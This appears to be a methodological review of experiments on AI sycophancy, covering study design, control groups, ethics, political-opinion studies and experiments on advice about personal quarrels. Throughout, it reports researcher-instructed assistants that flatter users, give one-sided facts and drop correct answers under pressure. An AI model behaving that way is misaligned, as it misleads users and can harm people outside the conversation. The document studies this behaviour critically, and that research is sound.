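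People who read someone else's conversation may also notice more sycophancy than the person in it. Rehani and colleagues suggest that users who think they are right may take sycophancy for appropriate agreement. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants with the sycophantic assistant and 8% of those with the critical one described their assistant as objective or unbiased in written comments. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* offers a scale for the user's own impression, adapted from research on ingratiation in organisations. At the end of a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their assistant had validated and challenged them. They also tested the assistants before the study and had a model judge a sample of the conversations.

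If participants report no difference but outside raters see a large one, the manipulation may have worked without participants noticing, which would itself be a finding. But asking participants about flattery before measuring the outcome is risky, because it may lead them to discount what they have just read.

A strong manipulation can still have a small effect on the outcome. Suppose each additional standard deviation of perceived sycophancy raises certainty by 0.1 standard deviations. A manipulation of d = 2.32 would then raise certainty by only about 0.23 standard deviations, and a weaker link would make the effect too small for most studies to detect. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the manipulation check showed that the assistants behaved as intended, yet the sycophantic and neutral groups ended with almost the same intellectual humility (d = 0.01).

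### What changes along with agreement

Instructing an assistant to agree with users usually changes other features of its replies too, most obviously their warmth. In both studies in which Rehani and colleagues tested the final scale, people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also rated it as more empathetic. If users of a warm, agreeable assistant become more certain, the warmth might be responsible.

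Making an assistant more sycophantic can also change how much information it gives. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant mentioned fewer objective facts than the baseline version and gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one. Its users might therefore have made different choices because they knew less, even if praise didn't influence them.

Length matters because a longer reply has room for more arguments. The researchers had told their assistants to keep replies to about two sentences, and they wondered whether this made the baseline version less sycophantic than a real product. When they removed the instruction, the baseline assistant's first replies grew from 40 words to 84 on average, but the share of supporting arguments hardly changed, going from 64.3% to 62.3%. The test rules out that worry, but a study whose sycophantic and neutral assistants wrote replies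 of different lengths would still need to control for length.

Sycophantic replies can also overlook other people. In the live chats on real conflicts, the sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person less often than the critical one, and it raised that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that their sycophantic assistant gave advice that was less prosocial and more focused on the user than their other assistants gave.

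A factorial design can separate the effects of some of these features by varying two or more of them independently, so that every combination occurs. The table gives invented average certainty scores for an experiment that varies agreement and warmth.

| | Plain tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Agrees with the user | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Agreement raises certainty by 0.8 in either tone, and warmth raises it by 0.2 whether or not the assistant agrees. If researchers compared only a warm, agreeing assistant with a plain, challenging one, they would find a difference of 1.0 and might attribute all of it to agreement. The full design can also show an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the other. If certainty with the warm, agreeing assistant were 4.8 instead of 4.2, warmth would raise certainty by 0.8 when the assistant agrees but only by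 0.2 when it challenges the user.

Cheng and colleagues used this design in an experiment with 804 people. They independently varied the reply's verdict and its style, which was either machine-like or informal and personal, like a message from a close friend. Whatever the verdict, the friendly style had no significant effect on how right participants thought they were or on their willingness to repair the conflict. Warmth is therefore unlikely to explain the verdict's effect in that experiment.

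Other teams have separated different pairs of features. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* separated slant from tone. Sun and Wang (2026), as described by Conlon and Schwardmann, distinguished agreement from flattery when measuring trust. One of the political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* separated one-sided facts from validation, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the chat, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

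Some features are hard to separate because they may be part of how sycophancy works. An assistant that tells Daniel he is right is unlikely to describe the quarrel from his manager's side. If researchers made the sycophantic and critical assistants discuss the manager equally often, they would learn what approval does on its own, but they would also remove one way a real sycophantic assistant might mislead Daniel. Researchers should separate the features if they want to know which one to fix, and leave them together if they want to know a product's total effect.

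### How the comparison decides the result

Researchers can measure a sycophantic assistant's effect only by comparing it with something else, and studies have used several different comparisons. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns people to five groups and then measures their certainty on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented.

| Group | Average certainty |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic assistant | 4.2 |
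| No-chat control | 4.0 |
| Default assistant | 3.9 |
| Neutral assistant | 3.8 |
| Challenging assistant | 3.2 |

Sycophancy raises certainty by 1.0 compared with a challenging assistant, by 0.4 compared with a neutral one, and by 0.2 compared with no chat. All three figures come from the same people. Access to the default assistant lowers certainty by 0.1. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that sycophantic AI makes people surer of themselves or that using AI makes them less sure.

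The largest difference in certainty, 1.0, is between the sycophantic and challenging groups. Only 0.2 of it comes from the sycophantic assistant raising certainty above the level people reach without a chat. The other 0.8 comes from the challenging assistant lowering certainty below that level. With only these two groups, researchers could not separate the two effects, and readers might attribute the whole difference to sycophancy.

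Each contrast answers a different practical question.

| Contrast | Difference in certainty | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic minus challenging | +1.0 | How much depends on whether an assistant takes the user's side or argues against it? |
| Sycophantic minus neutral | +0.4 | What does active affirmation add to a balanced conversation? |
| Sycophantic minus default | +0.3 | What would happen if a company made its present product more sycophantic? |
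| Sycophantic minus no chat | +0.2 | Is a person's certainty higher after consulting a sycophantic assistant than after consulting none? |
| Default minus neutral | +0.1 | What would change if a company removed the sycophancy its product already has? |
| Default minus no chat | −0.1 | What does access to a present-day assistant do overall? |

A school deciding whether to allow chatbots needs the last contrast, while a developer deciding whether to retrain a model needs the contrast between default and neutral. In this example, removing the existing sycophancy lowers certainty by 0.1, a tenth of the difference between the two extremes.

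The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues produced a result of this kind. Participants with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Without the neutral assistant, the researchers might have concluded that affirmation makes people more certain.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the direction of the sycophantic assistant's estimated effect depends on the comparison. Relative to no chat, the baseline assistant brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic assistant brought them closer by only 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. The more sycophantic assistant therefore left people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the baseline did. A study that compared only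 the two assistants would have reported that sycophancy drives people apart, and could not have shown that neither assistant left them further apart than no chat did.

Before running their rule-discovery experiment, Batista and Griffiths predicted that feedback confirming a participant's guess would raise confidence at least as much as feedback from the default GPT-5.1, and that both would raise it more than disconfirming feedback. Stating the expected order in advance lets a team test where the default assistant falls between the extremes, which a study with two groups cannot do.

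However, the default assistant changes over time. A result for the default GPT-4o describes a product that its maker has since replaced, and the same model may behave differently in a consumer app. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote their baseline prompt to imitate ChatGPT and compared its first replies with replies they had collected from ChatGPT. When a study's conclusions are about "AI" in general, this check matters as much as the check on the sycophantic version.

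A no-chat control also has a problem, because people who chat spend more time on the matter and put their reasons into words. Either could change their minds even if the assistant's answers were useless. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group went straight to the decision, while the others chatted for about three minutes. Longer chats did not bring people closer together, which suggests that the extra time was not the cause. But participants influenced how long they chatted, and the limits of two and a half and four minutes left little room for variation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the control group filled in a survey at the beginning and end, while the other groups discussed their problems in 12 sessions. A difference between the control group and the others could come from repeated reflection as well as from the AI.

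Researchers can give the control group a task other than talking to a model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants gave their opinion on a topic in public policy, finance or health. Some then talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group turned over cards with information about the topic that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what a persuasive conversation adds to reading slanted information. It doesn't measure the effect of the conversation compared with no information at all, which would probably be larger.

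### What participants suspect

Participants who know which assistant they have may let that affect their answers, so researchers keep them blind to their group. Ibrahim and colleagues did so in all their studies, and participants who tried several assistants saw them labelled only "Model A", "Model B" and "Model C". Blinding is more limited here than in a drug trial, where the pills look alike, because the treatment is the text participants read. Someone whose assistant praises every sentence may work out what the study is about.

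A participant who guesses the hypothesis may try to confirm it, or resist it to avoid looking gullible. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* included an open question about what participants thought the study's purpose was. Researchers can use answers to such a question to repeat the analysis without those who guessed correctly, although people may think of a purpose only when asked.

Asking participants for their opinion just before the chat can reveal the study's purpose and may make them stick to their answer. But researchers need an earlier answer to measure how much each person's opinion changes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of warnings about manipulative chatbots, separated the first ratings from the conversation so that participants' stated beliefs were less fresh in their minds when the chat began. Researchers can also ask about many topics and have participants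 discuss only one.

Mentioning the experiment in the system prompt might also make a model less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote in their system prompt that the user was taking part in a research study. When they deleted that sentence, the share of supporting arguments in the baseline assistant's first replies went from 64.3% to 62.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### One assistant per person or several

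Researchers can have each participant talk to one assistant (a between-person design) or several (a within-person design). A within-person design compares the same person's answers across assistants. This removes stable differences between people, such as a general tendency to feel certain, so the study needs fewer participants.

The reduction in sample size from a within-person study depends on how strongly people's answers under the two conditions correlate. If the correlation is *r* and the scores are equally spread in both conditions, a within-person study needs (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 times as many people as a between-person study for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 people give as precise an estimate as 800 people split evenly into two groups.

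But using one assistant may change how people see another's replies. After a flattering chatbot, an ordinary one may seem harsh. Each of Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,510 participants completed ten different tasks, three or four in each condition, in random order. If the baseline assistant had seemed critical only by contrast, its effect should have changed as people met more of the flattering version. The effect was similar in the first five tasks and the last five, and the researchers found no trend across the ten positions. Comparing only each participant's first task would avoid this contrast entirely but discard nine-tenths of the data.

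Whether each participant should use one assistant or several depends on the outcome being measured. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants talk briefly to all three assistants to find out which they preferred, since people need to try assistants before they can choose sensibly among them. They gave each person only one assistant when studying three weeks of use, because a habit formed with a sycophantic assistant in the first week would have carried over to a neutral one in the second.

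### Staged conversations and recruited participants

Participants in experiments often can't choose when to ask an assistant for advice or when to stop, as people ordinarily do. Cheng and colleagues' live chats lasted eight rounds, and Ibrahim and colleagues required at least seven turns in each session of their long study, so someone who would normally close the window after a flattering reply had to keep going. Conlon and Schwardmann supplied an editable opening message that stated the participant's leaning. This gave the assistant a view to agree with, but users who ask an open question at home may not state one.

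The choice of topic can raise or lower the measured effect of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 16 prompts about actions of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because validating them could do harm. Cheng and colleagues chose vignettes on which GPT-4o and human readers disagreed. Results from such topics show what sycophancy can do where it matters most, but they probably overstate its effect in an average conversation. The live chats covered fairly minor conflicts in which either side might have had a point, so they provide little evidence about a crisis. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided picking topics to suit a hypothesis by taking 30 tasks from earlier research by other economists. Many of those tasks, such as dividing a few dollars, involve less emotion than a quarrel with a partner.

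Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people for the live chats but excluded 881 because only people who recalled a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples could take part. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair among the remaining 800, but they may not represent everyone who asks an assistant about a conflict.

Most of these studies recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Conlon and Schwardmann report that their sample had similar proportions of women and white participants to the US adult population, but 58.7% had a college degree, compared with 33.6% of US adults, and participants were about five years younger on average. Paid participants also read carefully because they may lose their payment if they fail an attention check. People who use an assistant late at night, upset and in a hurry, may react differently.

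Participants who leave partway through can undo the benefit of random assignment. If people who dislike criticism abandon a challenging assistant, those who remain will be unusually tolerant of it. In the three-week study, 15.7% of participants with an AI failed to complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of the control group failed to complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout across conditions, and they analysed participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they finished. In Batista and Griffiths' shorter study, 53 of the 557 participants also never gave a final answer about the rule.

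### The ethics of exposing people to validation

To test whether validation harms people, researchers have to validate some participants when they may be wrong. In the live chats on real conflicts, an assistant might have told a participant who had treated a friend badly that the behaviour was justified. Participants in the other group risked undeserved blame.

Cheng and colleagues reduced these risks by choosing low-stakes conflicts and leaving out matters such as physical abuse. Afterwards, they told participants whether their assistant had been set to agree or disagree, and explained that its stance was part of the experiment and not a judgment of them. They also withheld the conversations from their public data to protect participants' privacy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used a more extensive debriefing, with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz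 to make sure participants had understood.

A debriefing works best before anyone has acted on the advice. This is easy to arrange after a 20-minute session, but in a three-week study, a participant may end a friendship after the second conversation and learn the purpose of the study only after the twelfth. Studies of lasting effects therefore also need safeguards while they are running, such as checking on participants between sessions and stopping the sycophantic condition for anyone who seems to be getting worse.

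No ethics board should let researchers randomly assign people with delusions or suicidal thoughts to an assistant that affirms them. Cheng and colleagues argue that real harms could be far more severe than those in their experiments, because commercial models also endorse plainly harmful actions. Researchers cannot test that claim directly with experiments that use minor conflicts and healthy volunteers.

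## Political and policy opinions

Political opinions are easier to experiment on than real quarrels, because making someone's view of gun control slightly firmer is unlikely to damage a friendship. They also have familiar opposing sides, so researchers know in advance what agreeing with a participant would involve. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments of this kind, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models.

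### How far attitudes moved

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. According to PsyPost, one group's assistant had instructions to validate the participant's view of gun control, and another group's to question it. A third group discussed gun control with the default GPT-4o. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. All participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

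The pets control removes any effect of simply using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice, but not the effect of thinking about gun control for several minutes.

The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 participants, using GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and dropped the default assistant.

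The shifts were small. According to preprint figures quoted by Iyer, the sycophantic assistant raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the challenging assistant lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. If we assume, for illustration, that scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the two increases would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.11 and 0.16. If both extremity figures use the pets group as their baseline, the sycophantic and challenging groups ended 4.96 points apart, and the challenging assistant produced almost half of that gap.

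Later accounts of the preprint differ on two points, one of which is whether ordinary chatbots made people more extreme. Rathje and colleagues had predicted that the default GPT-4o would, but its effect was not significant. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising the results for all four topics, also report no effect of standard models. The data therefore do not support a general claim that chatbots polarise their users.

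The challenging assistant made people more moderate, rather than merely failing to make them more extreme. The drop of 2.28 points is relative to people who talked about pets, and the preprint's abstract also reports a decrease in certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann write more cautiously that the instructed assistants only "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Both descriptions fit the third experiment, in which the effect depended on whether the assistant supplied facts.

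Besides raising people's opinions of themselves, the sycophantic assistants made the conversations more enjoyable, and people consistently chose them over challenging ones. Participants also saw the sycophantic assistants as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The challenging assistants were biased, because they had instructions to argue against participants, but participants did not notice that the sycophantic ones were just as slanted in the other direction.

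### Slanted facts and kind words

The third experiment used a factorial design to separate the effect of validation from that of one-sided information. Participants talked to an assistant that either agreed with them or challenged them, and that either gave facts or did not.

People who talked to the agreeing version ended with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the challenging version, but only when the assistants gave facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment.

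Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, show how this can happen without a single false statement. Suppose there are ten well-established facts about gun control, five favouring each side. An agreeable assistant tells Ana, a supporter, three facts that favour it, and tells Ben, an opponent, three that count against it. Both replies would get full marks on a benchmark of factual accuracy. But if Ana and Ben each treat their three facts as a fair sample of the evidence, their opinions will move further apart.

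The experiment compared two extremes, so some of the gap may come from facts that opposed participants' views. It found no difference between the versions without facts, but validation could have had an effect too small to detect. In the ranked-choice voting study, *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a sycophantic tone did have an effect on its own.

If the result holds, a developer who removed praise but kept the one-sided facts would make the assistant less enjoyable without making it less polarising. Giving facts from both sides in a friendly tone might reduce polarisation while making the assistant only slightly less enjoyable.

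Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, reached a similar conclusion with spoken conversations. They asked people in the UK whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some participants then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers instructed one version to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and another to maintain that it had gone too far, and they gave a third no position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views, so they too put their opinion into words. The final sample contained 616 people.

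Both versions that took a position moved participants' opinions towards it, and the pro-feminist version moved them further. To measure sycophancy, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label all 452 transcripts by whether the assistant had avoided seriously challenging the user's opinion, either by agreeing or by softening its objections until they had no force. Gemini's labels matched a human coder's about 92% of the time on a test set. It labelled nearly every conversation sycophantic. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but it affected how participants experienced the conversation.

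This evidence is weaker than that from the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, because Frantzi and colleagues did not assign sycophancy at random. Almost every conversation was also sycophantic, which left few others for comparison, so the study could easily have missed a real association. Still, the transcripts show that an assistant can disagree with the user while remaining deferential in manner. In such a conversation, the kind words may reinforce the user's opinion while the arguments weaken it. On average, opinions moved in the direction of the arguments.

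### Moving everyone the same way

GPT-4o with no assigned position also shifted opinions in the pro-feminist direction. The default assistant in Rathje and colleagues' experiments could have shifted opinions in one direction too, despite the null result, because average extremity can stay the same when supporters and opponents move in the same direction, as when Ana and Ben both moved up the scale.

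The default GPT-4o may therefore have changed opinions on gun control without making them more extreme on average. To find out, researchers would need to also compare average positions, reported separately for people who started on each side.

Some commentators expect ordinary assistants to unify opinion in this way. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI tends to steer users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. Whether that is welcome depends on how good the consensus is. On a contested question such as how far feminism should go, nudging millions of people in one direction raises a different concern from telling each of them they are right.

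### Four versions of a newer model

Naveed and Fain tested several degrees of sycophancy in one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Their "objective" persona was told to put accuracy first, point out flaws, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The default persona had no added instructions. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed users first and raised concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona was told never to say that a user was wrong.

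Before recruiting participants, the researchers tested all four personas on published benchmarks. One set of questions came from a survey of language-technology researchers. Each question offers two answers and indicates which one the user favours, so an impartial model should agree with the user about half the time. The objective persona agreed 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 89.5%. The table shows some of the other results.

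| | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct after repeated pressure to give a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Correct on general knowledge, with no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

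The last row shows that the instructions did not make the model less knowledgeable. The hard-sycophantic persona answered neutral questions as well as the others did, but abandoned its correct answers when a user objected. The two sycophantic personas validated users equally often, but the harder one was much more likely to tell both parties to a quarrel that they were not to blame. When users said that they liked a piece of work, the default's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, a higher rate than for either the hard-sycophantic persona (90.4%) or the objective one (65.2%).

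In the opinion study, each of the 200 US participants talked with one persona about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their agreement and confidence on five-point scales. The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, partly because an interface fault let some participants stop early.

| Share of discussions in which | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
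|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| The opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

The first row gives the figures behind the null result on opinion change. The measure used there counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "neither". The second row separates these two kinds of change. About half of the changes made opinions stronger with the objective persona, compared with three quarters with the default.

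Compared with the default, the objective persona also moved people an average of 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals (95% interval 0.16 to 0.56). Naveed and Fain point out that this is not the same as moving people away from their starting position or towards a correct one. All three statements proposed a change, and an assistant told to look for flaws may find more to say against a proposal than for it.

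Confidence rose by 0.38 points on average across all discussions, and the average change did not differ significantly between personas. However, confidence was more likely to fall with the objective persona than with the default. The odds of a fall (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about five times as high, after adjustment for topic and starting answers. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.9 to 13.6, because falls were rare. If the groups were equal in size, there were about 21 falls with the objective persona and 5 with the default.

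The finding is also less certain than the fivefold difference suggests. When Naveed and Fain tested for any difference among the four personas and corrected for the number of outcomes they examined, the p-value was 0.056, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The results also don't fit a simple pattern, because users of the hard-sycophantic persona lost confidence more often than users of the default. Some may have distrusted such ready agreement, or the difference may be due to chance.

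Participants rated the objective persona lower on respect (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona) and satisfaction (3.76, against 4.41 for the default). Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. Participants may have disliked being contradicted, but they may also have disliked the objective persona's bluntness, since it was instructed to skip praise, correct users directly and be brief.

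A small experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, 2026) suggests that people can trust an assistant without it agreeing with them. Participants trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that opposed their views, with average ratings of 5.49 and 4.56. A chatbot that reinforced their views scored 5.17. If this holds for other assistants, developers could have them present both sides of an argument without losing users' trust.

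### Feedback on an email

Naveed and Fain also studied a task in which too much praise could plausibly do damage. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from their assigned persona, and revised the draft themselves, since the assistants were not allowed to rewrite it. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5, with no indication of which was which.

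The emails improved with every persona, by 0.24 points with the hard-sycophantic one and 0.34 with the objective one. Final scores did not differ significantly between personas after adjustment for first-draft quality. Users of the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than users of the default persona, with an interval from 0.13 lower to 0.18 higher, so a large advantage for either is unlikely. Users of the objective persona added about 15 words to each email, compared with about 7 for users of the soft-sycophantic persona, but the extra words did not raise their grades.

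The task gave sycophancy little chance to do harm. Nearly two thirds of participants rated their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones is fairly easy to write. All four personas also had instructions to identify problems with clarity, grammar, tone and completeness, which may have made even the hard-sycophantic persona a reasonably useful critic. A flattering assistant could do more harm to someone with a seriously flawed business plan, for whom the most useful feedback might be to abandon the idea.

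### Why the results look different

Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic assistants made opinions more extreme, while Naveed and Fain found no difference in how often opinions changed. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies measured change. The shift that Rathje and colleagues found, 2.68 points out of 100, is about a tenth of one step on a five-point scale, or less, depending on how they scaled extremity. Most people who moved that far would choose the same answer again on a five-point scale. The results are closer where the studies used the most similar measures. In both, the assistant that pushed back left fewer people with strengthened views.

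The studies also used different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a conversation about pets. Naveed and Fain had no such control group, so they could only compare their sycophantic personas with a default assistant that already validated users in 78% of benchmark replies. Making an already agreeable assistant more validating may change little. The studies' findings on the default assistant conflict more clearly. In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, the assistant instructed to validate users had an effect that the default did not, whereas Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas strengthened opinions no more often than the default did.

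The topics may explain part of this. Many Americans have argued about guns and abortion for years and already know which side they are on, so an assistant can easily pick facts for that side. People who have given little thought to a four-day week may have weaker views for an assistant to reinforce, and may change their minds during the chat for reasons of their own. The studies also used different models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, which is a small version of a later model. Naveed and Fain's benchmarks measured GPT-5.4-mini's agreement and validation, but not whether the facts it gave in the discussions were one-sided. If facts matter most, as the third experiment indicates, comparing the studies requires that measurement.

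The first experiment by Rathje and colleagues had about 270 people in each group, while Naveed and Fain's study had about 50 per group, each of whom took part in three discussions. An effect as small as the one in the larger study could easily go unnoticed in the smaller one.

Other follow-ups have not settled the matter. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI but hardly changed attitudes to the cars. At the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. Their experiment could show whether the effect keeps growing when an assistant is more sycophantic than the default.

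### What a small shift after one chat means

An average shift of 2.68 points could mean that everyone became slightly more extreme, or that nine people in ten did not move at all and the tenth moved by 27 points. The second pattern would be more worrying. Reporting how many participants moved by more than, say, ten points would help distinguish the two.

Survey questions can also cause some of the change they are meant to measure. In two of the three experiments in *Rating our certainty*, asking people how confident they were made their ratings of agreement or liking more polarised, possibly because stating confidence commits people to their first reaction. Rathje and colleagues put the same questions to the pets group, so a comparison with that group removes this effect on average. Naveed and Fain had no group that answered the questions without discussing the proposals, so the questionnaire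 may have caused part of the general rise in confidence they observed.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that persuasion by a chatbot can outlast the conversation. In one comparison, 53 participants rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments as no less likeable or convincing than a control chatbot. That chatbot pushed people towards a position its designers had chosen, whereas a sycophantic assistant strengthens views people already hold, which may return to their usual strength after the conversation.

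How quickly a small effect fades determines how much it matters to someone who talks politics with an assistant every week. If each conversation added 2.68 points and none of the shift faded, ten conversations would add about 27 points. If half of the accumulated shift faded between conversations, the total would level off at about 5.4 points. If all of it faded, the person would never be more than 2.68 points from where they started. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes after a single conversation, so their results are compatible with all three possibilities.

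## Judgments about one's own part in a conflict

When someone asks an assistant about a quarrel, the answer can affect a person outside the conversation, such as a friend who is owed an apology. In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments on such advice, with 2,405 people. GPT-4o wrote all the replies. People who received replies approving of their conduct felt more in the right, and were less willing to make amends, than people who received replies condemning it.

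| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in different styles | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | about 800 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the estimated effect of approval compared with condemnation, on a 1-to-7 scale. The first row's estimates are for replies in a plain style. With both styles combined, the group averages differed by +2.04 and −1.45. In the live chat, the 95% interval runs from 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and from −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair, so neither effect is likely to be due to chance. These differences are much larger than the shifts of a few points in a hundred in the political experiments, but the comparison assistant here was also much harsher.

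The effects remained when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI, and none of these traits significantly changed how large the effects were. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. That may be true, but the study could have missed considerable differences in susceptibility between groups, because detecting them takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect.

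### Quarrels that participants imagined

In one of the four stories, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and quietly tells their parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day. The approving reply said he had "handled the situation as cautiously as possible". The condemning reply called his actions "poorly thought out" and said he should have waited for a more private moment.

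The two replies differ in more than their verdicts. The condemning one gives reasons, taken from a human commenter, about the sister-in-law's feelings and the choice of her home for the announcement. A reader who had not thought of these might reasonably become less sure that the man was right, even without a verdict. The difference of about two points therefore reflects the influence of both the verdict and the arguments for it.

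The ratings are also hard to interpret because participants answered as the person in the story. Someone might think the man was thoughtless but still give a high rating, because a man who had just read a kind reply would feel justified. Part of the effect could then reflect participants' guesses about how flattery affects other people.

### Quarrels from participants' own lives

The live chat avoids this second problem. Participants described a conflict of their own that resembled one of four examples, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner or leaving a sibling out of a party. The researchers chose situations in which either side might have had a point. Participants then talked to either the approving or the condemning version of GPT-4o for eight rounds, and could argue with it or ask for a judgment.

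Both versions had instructions to be polite and empathic and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about it. The drop in willingness to repair therefore probably came mostly from how participants saw their own conduct, not from advice against apologising. Ordinary assistants often suggest a next step unprompted, and may propose a conciliatory message even while telling a user they did nothing wrong. The experiment provides little evidence of how such mixed advice would affect people.

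The effects were about half as large as in the first experiment with imagined quarrels, or less. Cheng and colleagues report the differences both in points and as percentages of the condemned group's average, so the approximate average of each group can be worked out:

| | Condemned | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, imagined quarrel | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Feeling in the right, real quarrel | 4.2 | 5.2 |
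| Willingness to repair, imagined quarrel | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Willingness to repair, real quarrel | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People who received approval felt about equally justified whether the quarrel was real or imagined. People who were condemned felt less guilty when the quarrel was real, so the gap between the two groups was smaller for real quarrels. Even after eight rounds with an assistant that told them they were wrong, people in real quarrels rated themselves as slightly more right than wrong on a scale with a midpoint of 4. They may have found the criticism easier to dismiss because they knew things about their quarrels that they had not told the assistant. The real quarrels were also more ambiguous than the imagined ones, so the comparison cannot isolate the reason.

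Willingness to repair followed a different pattern, in which the approved groups differed while the condemned groups were close together. Approval weakened the inclination to make amends, but even after eight rounds of it, the average participant with a real quarrel still leaned towards doing so.

### The messages to the other person

In the experiments with imagined quarrels, participants also wrote to the other person in the story. Of those who had read a condemning reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

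According to the methods that Cheng and colleagues describe, these messages were addressed to fictional characters such as the sister-in-law, and participants in the live chat wrote only about their impression of the assistant. Fortune (2026) wrongly reports that the 800 people in the live chat wrote a letter to the person they had really quarrelled with, which would be stronger evidence because such a letter is close to a real apology.

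The instructions for the messages also affect how much we can learn from them. They required at least two sentences "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". Participants had just read a reply that answered this question, and some may have borrowed its answer to complete the task. If they had been asked to write whatever they would want to say next, they could have taken no position on blame, which is probably how many people begin to make up after a quarrel.

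### Tone, authorship and trust

Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles to test whether flattering replies influence people because they sound like a friend. The friendly version of the condemning reply to the expectant father began "Hey there", presented its criticism as the honesty of a friend, and ended with a heart. The friendly style did not significantly change how participants judged the quarrel. For condemning replies, its estimated effect on feeling in the right was 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.47. The style could still have a modest effect, but not one close to the effect of the verdict.

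Labeling the reply as human or AI affected trust but not these judgments, so a "written by AI" label may make readers more suspicious without protecting them from the reply's influence.

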